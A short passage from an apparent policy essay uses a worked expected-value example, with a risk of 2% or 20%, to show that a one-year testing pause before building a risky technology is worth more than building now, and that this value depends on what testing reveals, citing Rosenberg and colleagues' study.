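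A temporary limit reduces that damage. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Building now is worth −0.1 on average, and never building is worth 0. Suppose also that a year's pause for testing loses 3% of the benefit but shows which figure is right, and that the regulator then allows building only if the tests show a 2% risk. The pause is worth about 0.39 on average, or about 0.16 if the tests give the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

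All of this value comes from what people learn during the pause. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study expected that even one of their best test questions would narrow their disagreement by only about a twentieth. If the regulator learned nothing from a year of testing, its choice would still depend on how it averaged 2% and 20%.
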